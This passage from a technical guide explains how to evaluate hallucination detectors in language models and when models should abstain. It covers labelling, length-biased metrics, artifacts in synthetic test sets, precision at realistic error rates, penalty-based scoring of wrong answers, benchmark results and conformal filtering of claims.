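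2. Collect answers from the model in use, to questions its users ask. Have people label them without seeing the detector's scores.
3. Hold out whole topics. If the detector learned from questions about medicine and law, test it on engineering.
4. Run simple baselines on the same answers, such as their length, their perplexity, and a plain request to a language model to judge them.
5. Fix the alarm threshold in advance, then report what share of the false claims the detector catches and what share of its alarms are right.

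Labelling is the expensive part, because the precision of the result depends on how many false claims the annotators find. If 5% of claims are false, 1,000 labelled claims contain about 50 false ones. A detector that catches 40 of them has a measured catch rate of 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. False claims can be much rarer than that. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a test of detectors for scientific peer reviews, two experts compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations. With only 20 errors, the margin for the same catch rate would be about 18 points.

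### Deciding what counts as an error

Two studies from October 2026 show how much a detector's test results depend on the definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on factual questions with two open models. They used their rewording experiment to sort each model's errors into those that at least one variation corrected, those that persisted with full confidence, and those that persisted but with doubt expressed at least once. The methods received only the original question.

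On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven uncertainty-based detectors gave an average suspicion score of 0.61 to questions answered with expressed doubt, 0.54 to persistent confident errors and 0.43 to errors that some variation corrected. Kim and colleagues don't count expressed doubt as hallucination, so they consider the 0.61 a failure. A detector could do well on a test by flagging answers that already warn the reader.

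The evidence for that reading is weaker than it looks, because the model may have expressed doubt under only one of the variations and answered the original question with a confident falsehood. A high score would then be correct. The scores also differed so much between detectors that a gap of 0.07 means little. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by labelling each answer as right, wrong or declined, and reporting the three separately. About ten rewordings are enough to also separate persistent errors from those that depend on the wording, since ten gave nearly the same labels as 30.

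Detectors that highlight the false words in an answer are also hard to test, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov used 154 answers in which about eleven annotators each had marked the false passages, and scored each annotator against the others as if that person were a detector. The average F1 score was 0.65 when they compared the characters an annotator had marked with those marked by a majority of the others, and 0.29 when they counted only identical passages. A detector that scored 0.65 on the first measure would therefore agree with the annotators about as well as they agree with one another.

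Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit to a highlighted phrase that lies anywhere inside a marked passage. It does not penalize harmless differences in where people draw the boundary, but a detector could get a perfect score by highlighting one character per passage. Belikova and Rykov found this flaw themselves and recommend also reporting a measure of overlap. The experiment compares scoring rules on human annotations and does not rerun any detectors.

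### Labels that reward length

Many studies, including the one on diversion decoding, label answers automatically by their word overlap with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and computes an F1 score from the fraction of each text that the sequence makes up. Answers that score below 0.3 count as hallucinations. If the reference is one word and the answer has $n$ words including that one, the score is $2/(n+1)$, so every answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

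*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model replied that Jane Austen wrote the book and that it was published in 1813. The reference answer was only "1813", so the correct twelve-word reply scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination.

The team compared these labels with GPT-4o-mini's judgments of whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The AUROC figures below are for questions that people typed into Google. EigenScore measures how much the activations differ between repeated answers.

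| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| EigenScore | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

With word-overlap labels, counting the words in the answer beats all three detectors, because the labels partly measure length. Mistral's results changed most. Word overlap marked 7.8% of its answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no facts, the AUROC under word-overlap labels rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

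The reported 45.9% drop in perplexity's score for Mistral is the difference divided by the lower score. As a share of the original 0.85, the drop is 31%. Better labels can also raise a detector's score. On trivia questions with Llama, the judge's labels raised semantic entropy's score from 0.77 to 0.83.

Length remains a useful baseline even with the judge's labels, since wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included five worked examples, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A buyer would have to decide whether that lead justifies generating ten extra answers. The paper concludes that length can rival or exceed sophisticated detectors, but its best length measures also need repeated answers, because they use the average length of those answers or how much the length varies.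 These measures came within about 0.02 of semantic entropy.

The judge makes mistakes too. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers and considered 26% of those the judge had marked wrong to be correct, compared with 60% of those word overlap had marked wrong. The sample deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed, so neither figure is an overall error rate. The judge's labels also counted refusals as hallucinations. In one test, Llama declined 924 of 4,150 questions, so a detector could have raised its score just by recognising refusals.

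### Falsehoods written to order

HaluEval, one of the best-known test sets, avoids much of the cost of labelling by having ChatGPT write false answers on request. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a classifier that reached an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval. Classifiers of the same kind reached only 66–69% on RAGTruth and the team's own TRIVIA+, where the errors are ones that models made while answering normally. About a third of the examples in those two sets are false, compared with half in HaluEval, but this explains almost none of the gap, because a classifier that performed equally well would still score about 99% if only a third of the examples were false.

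More likely, the classifier learns to recognise how the false answers were written. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, while the true ones come from existing data. Janiak and colleagues found that the false answers also tend to be longer. In ordinary use, the same model writes both the true and the false statements, so these clues largely disappear.

*PARALLAX* (2026) measures the problem with a classifier that sees only an embedding of the answer's text. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal set and 0.71 on a medical one. If a detector that reads activations doesn't beat this baseline by at least 0.05, the paper attributes its result to differences in the text. No detector can pass this test on HaluEval, because it would need an AUROC of 1.03 and the maximum is 1. A detector that fails may still rely on something other than wording, but the test set can't show that it does.

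The labels in such a set can also be wrong. A model asked to write a falsehood may write something true, and an answer meant to be correct may contain an accidental error.

Natural errors are scarce, so researchers often select questions that produce more of them. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which a large model's answer shared almost no words with the reference. Belikova and Rykov would probably call the resulting errors semi-natural, their term for real errors that researchers made more frequent by choosing or changing the conditions. The frequency of these errors in a test set therefore can't be used to estimate how often a product makes them. Chen and colleagues also list seven properties that a good test set should have, including natural errors, human labels and long documents. TRIVIA+ is the only one of the 24 sets they compare that has all seven, but this is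 less impressive because they drew up the list themselves.

In their tests, a language model prompted to judge the answers did about as well as more specialised detectors, so a commercial detector ought to do better than that prompt. Systematic errors in the training labels, such as an automatic judge repeatedly mislabelling the same kind of answer, significantly reduced performance.

Holding out topics or whole datasets for testing helps catch a detector that has learned the peculiarities of one collection. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska and colleagues recommend tuning on one dataset and testing on another, even for methods that need no training. ReDeEP, for example, depends on settings that its developers chose for each dataset.

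The same caution applies when researchers use a detector to measure whether a model has improved. Chundru and Biswas trained a small model to prefer HaluEval's true answers to its false ones. The model's hallucination rate, as measured by their detector, fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. But the detector was also trained on HaluEval, as they acknowledge, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the style the detector reacts to.

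### How many alarms are right

Suppose a detector catches 80% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones. That is slightly better than the best entity probe by Obeso and colleagues, which caught 72% at the same rate of false alarms. If 5% of 1,000 claims are false, the detector catches 40 of the 50 false claims and flags 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms (30%) are right. If 20% of the claims are false, it catches 160 and wrongly flags 80, so 67% of its alarms are right.

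In general, if a share $\pi$ of claims is false, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the false claims and $f$ of the true ones, the share of alarms that are right (its precision) is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

On a set like HaluEval, where half the examples are false, the same detector would have a precision of 89%. On the 1,161 peer reviews, it would catch 16 of the 20 hallucinations and raise about 114 false alarms, for a precision of 12%. AUROC would be the same in all four cases because it doesn't depend on how common false claims are. A buyer who sees only the detector's AUROC can't tell whether the people checking its flags will spend most of their time on true claims.

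The developer can make alarms more reliable by raising the threshold. If 5% of claims are false, a detector that catches 80% of them can reach 80% precision only if it flags no more than about 1% of true claims. Few detectors come close to this, so in practice a higher threshold will let more false claims through. The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only runs a web search, seven wrong alarms in ten may be tolerable, but a lawyer who has to read a case each time will soon start ignoring the alarms.

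Annotators should also label a random sample of unflagged claims, because checking only the flagged ones doesn't reveal what the detector missed. In the 5% example, the detector leaves 865 claims unflagged, and 10 of them (1.2%) are false. That is an improvement on 5%, but a report with 100 unflagged claims would still contain about one error.

### When perfect detection is impossible

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector could ever establish with certainty that a model doesn't hallucinate. They represent a possible world as the set $K$ of statements true in it, and a language model as the set $G$ of statements it can write. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

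The detector is given a list of possible worlds but not which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, in an order it doesn't control, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would write a given statement. After some finite time, its verdict must be correct and stay correct. These assumptions are generous, because the examples contain no errors and the detector has unlimited computing power.

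Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists if and only if someone could eventually identify the real world from true statements alone. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out the conditions under which this is possible, and few collections of worlds meet them.

A small example shows the difficulty. Take an endless numbered list of statements, and suppose that either all of them are true or exactly one is false. The model writes every statement on the list. If statement 7 hasn't appeared among the true examples, it may be false, or it may simply come later. A detector that at some point settles on "no hallucination" would have done the same in a world where one of the statements still to come was false. A detector that never settles fails in the world where all of them are true. (The paper's own example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one whole number, doesn't show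 the difficulty, because the smallest number that appears identifies the world.)

Examples labelled as false remove the obstacle. Suppose the detector eventually sees every statement, true or false, with a correct label. It raises the alarm when it first sees a statement labelled false that the model can write, so the alarm eventually sounds if the model can write a falsehood, and only then. This works for any countable collection of worlds.

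Both results concern a single verdict on whether the model can ever hallucinate, with no limit on how long the detector takes to reach it. Neither result limits the AUROC of a real detector or the share of false claims it can catch. The positive result amounts to looking things up in an endless list of labelled errors. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

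The impossibility also depends on the kind of fact. If everyone has exactly one birthday and all the true birthdays eventually appear, each true date rules out 364 others, and a detector can work from true examples alone. But no list of a person's other activities contradicts a claim that they played the cello, so more true text may never show that the claim is false. Examples that people have checked and marked as false will help the developer more.

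## Deciding when the model should answer and when it should abstain

A detector's score prevents errors only if the system acts on it, for instance by withholding the answer. Whether to withhold an answer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Most tests of language models score the two equally.

### Why guessing pays, and how a penalty changes that

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays it has never seen will get about three right and 997 wrong, yet it will rank above a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

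Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its suggested scores are 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives post-training because developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and models. That is plausible, but no experiment compares models developed under different scoring rules. The incentive to guess can't be overwhelming, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declines more than half the questions on a well-known factual test, while leaderboards still ranked models mainly by accuracy.

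The remedy is to subtract $L$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty has to be

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
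| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds, and the *Nature* version corrects the penalty to 3. Awarding $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer leads to the same decisions. Exam boards have long penalized wrong answers, for example in India's JEE engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

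### Telling the model the penalty

If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model can't adjust how often it abstains to match. A model that abstains often enough for a penalty of 9 will abstain too often when the penalty is 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" evaluation, in which the prompt states how the test scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

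*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the term "behavioural calibration" for a model that answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. (The preprint's definition has the inequality backwards.) An evaluator can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds. Of the answers a model gives at 0.5 but withholds at 0.75, between 50% and 75% should be right.

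The *Nature* article reports tests of four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It also reports tests of a simple consistency check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

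| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

For all four models, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cares about an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raised all four scores, even though the prompt didn't mention the penalty.

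Even without the check, describing the scoring and its penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

Kalai and colleagues report that, with open rubrics, the mitigation helps at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the model never abstained and instead picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. This gain therefore doesn't show that a model can abstain without lowering its score when it is graded on accuracy.

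At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

### Three ways to calculate a hallucination rate

The same article's results for two smaller models show how much a "hallucination rate" depends on its denominator. The last two rows are calculated from the first three.

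| SimpleQA, no scoring rule in the prompt | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |

GPT-5-mini's error rate is 21%, 57% or 25%, depending on the definition. The model answers 21% of all questions wrongly. Of the questions it answers, it gets 57% wrong, and this is the figure a reader needs after receiving an answer. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it answers 25% wrongly and abstains on the rest.

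When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to always make its best guess, the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so the model had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer. Its accuracy also overtook o4-mini's, which was 20.2% under the same instruction.

SimpleQA's F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It still rewards a lot of guessing, because a guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-5-mini has an F-score of about 23%, so a guess with a 12% chance of being right would raise it. *SimpleQA Verified*, a 2025 revision with 1,000 questions and cleaner labels, uses the same kind of score.

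### Current results

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above 0, and the best scored 13.

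Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* appeared in October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new questions, so the change of questions can't explain the rise from 13 to 54.

The published hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct (wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions). It gives a very different impression from accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 11%. The other figures below are derived from the published ones, assuming partial answers score zero.

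| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of responses not correct | 11% | 69% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 45 | about 2 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | about 18 | about −130 |

On these figures, Fable is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. Either model might behave differently if the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer. The models answered without search or other tools, so the results don't show how often a chatbot that searches the web would be wrong.

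A low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In an earlier edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

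AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models abstain when they should. Many of its questions have no good answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary details or concern something nobody knows. Across 20 datasets and 20 models, larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training for reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. Those models are now more than a year old, so the figures don't measure current ones, but they are a reason to test a reasoning model on unanswerable questions.

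### Objections to penalising wrong answers

Penalties for wrong answers will change little if developers are judged mainly on tests without them. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of popular benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking, has already moved in this direction. It gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

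Those weights reward a guess only if it is likely enough to be right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 35. It earns 5 index points for accuracy and 3.5 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 8.5. If it answers ten more questions and gets five right, the total falls to 8.28. If it gets seven right, the total rises to 8.61. For this model, a guess needs roughly a 60% chance of being right to raise the total. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions that gives points only for right answers. A model that doesn't know which test it is taking can't follow the best strategy on both, and an open rubric would solve that problem.

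Another objection is that users want answers and rarely say how confident the model should be. Kalai and colleagues concede that prompts without a scoring rule are closer to real use. A model could also learn to abstain only when a prompt mentions a penalty. A developer can set a threshold in the system prompt, but the right one depends on the question, because an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous, while an invented meaning for an acronym is usually harmless. Users may also prefer a partial answer to none. "Sometime in autumn" would be a useful reply to a question about Kalai's birthday, but a test that sorts replies only into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions has no natural score for it.

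The most serious difficulty is that the model needs to know its chance of being right. In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori. They add that a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be, and this is the harder and more common case. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 show that leading models of late 2025 often misjudged how confident to be. A penalty gives developers a reason to fix this but doesn't tell them how.

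### Turning a detector score into a decision

A developer can estimate the missing probability $p$ from a detector's scores. They group labelled past answers by score, as in a calibration test, and use the share of right answers in a new answer's group as $p$. This step is needed because a raw score, such as a semantic entropy of 1.09, does not directly give the chance of an error.

The next step is to put a value on each possible action. Suppose that a plain answer is worth 1 if right and −9 if wrong. Adding a warning lowers the value of a right answer to 0.7 because the answer is less useful, but a wrong answer is then worth −3 because some readers check it. Suppose also that past searches were worth 0.3 on average, after allowing for their cost and remaining errors, and that referring the question to a person is worth 0.2.

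| Action | Average value | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | $10p-9$ | $p$ above 0.95 |
| Answer with a warning | $3.7p-3$ | $p$ between 0.89 and 0.95 |
| Search, then score the new answer | 0.3 | $p$ below 0.89, if the system hasn't searched yet |
| Refer to a person | 0.2 | $p$ still below about 0.86 after a search |

The values are invented, and a real developer would need to estimate them for each product. If searches became slower or found less, the system should answer with a warning more often. If experts were scarce, it should sometimes say "I don't know" instead of referring the question. The developer also needs new labels for answers written after a search, because the retrieved documents can change how likely an answer with a given uncertainty score is to be correct.

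This method also shows when a detector is too weak. If only 85% of the answers in the best-scoring group are right, no answer reaches the threshold for a plain reply. Lowering the threshold would hide the detector's weakness without making the answers any safer.

### Removing claims until an error rate holds

A long answer doesn't have to be accepted or rejected as a whole. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete its least certain claims, using a cut-off that limits how often a false claim gets through. The method is an application of conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off from past errors. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

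1. Collect $n$ answers to questions like those users ask, split them into claims, and label each claim true or false.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the number of repeated samples that support it.
3. For each answer, record the score of its most confident false claim. If the answer has no false claims, record a value below every possible score.
4. Sort these $n$ values from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will tolerate. From each new answer, delete every claim that scores no higher than this value.

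With 99 labelled answers and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th value. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest-confidence false claim is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The claim passes the cut-off only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance that the edited answer still contains a false claim is at most 10%.

The guarantee holds however poor the confidence scores are, because poor scores lead to more deletions and an empty answer counts as free of errors. A stricter guarantee requires more labelled answers. For an error rate of 1%, the developer needs at least 99 before the method gives any cut-off.

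The guarantee depends on correct labels and on new questions resembling the old ones. It can fail if the developer changes the model or users ask about new subjects. It also applies only to the average over all questions. Suppose nine questions in ten concern famous people, and 4% of the edited answers about them contain a false claim. Then 64% of the edited answers about everyone else could contain one without breaking the 10% guarantee.

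Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) address this weakness in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*. Their method adjusts the guarantee to the kind of question and weakens it where a strict guarantee would require deleting too much. They also train the confidence score so that the filter keeps more of the true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto report correctness guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output. This is harder for long answers, because one false claim makes the whole answer count as incorrect. The detector in the earlier example catches 80% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones. If 5% of claims are false and errors are independent, 18% of 20-claim answers will still contain a false claim after filtering. If 20% of claims are false, 56% of answers will. Reducing that 56% to 10% would require catching about 97% of false claims,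 and a detector set that strictly would also delete many more true ones.

The filter may delete claims the reader wanted. In a biography of an obscure chemist, it might keep her profession but delete her date of birth, even if the date was right. Deleting a claim can also change the meaning of what remains. If an answer says a court ruled for a tenant and a higher court later reversed the ruling, the filter may remove only the reversal. The remaining statement is true, so it satisfies the guarantee, but it would mislead anyone relying on the case.
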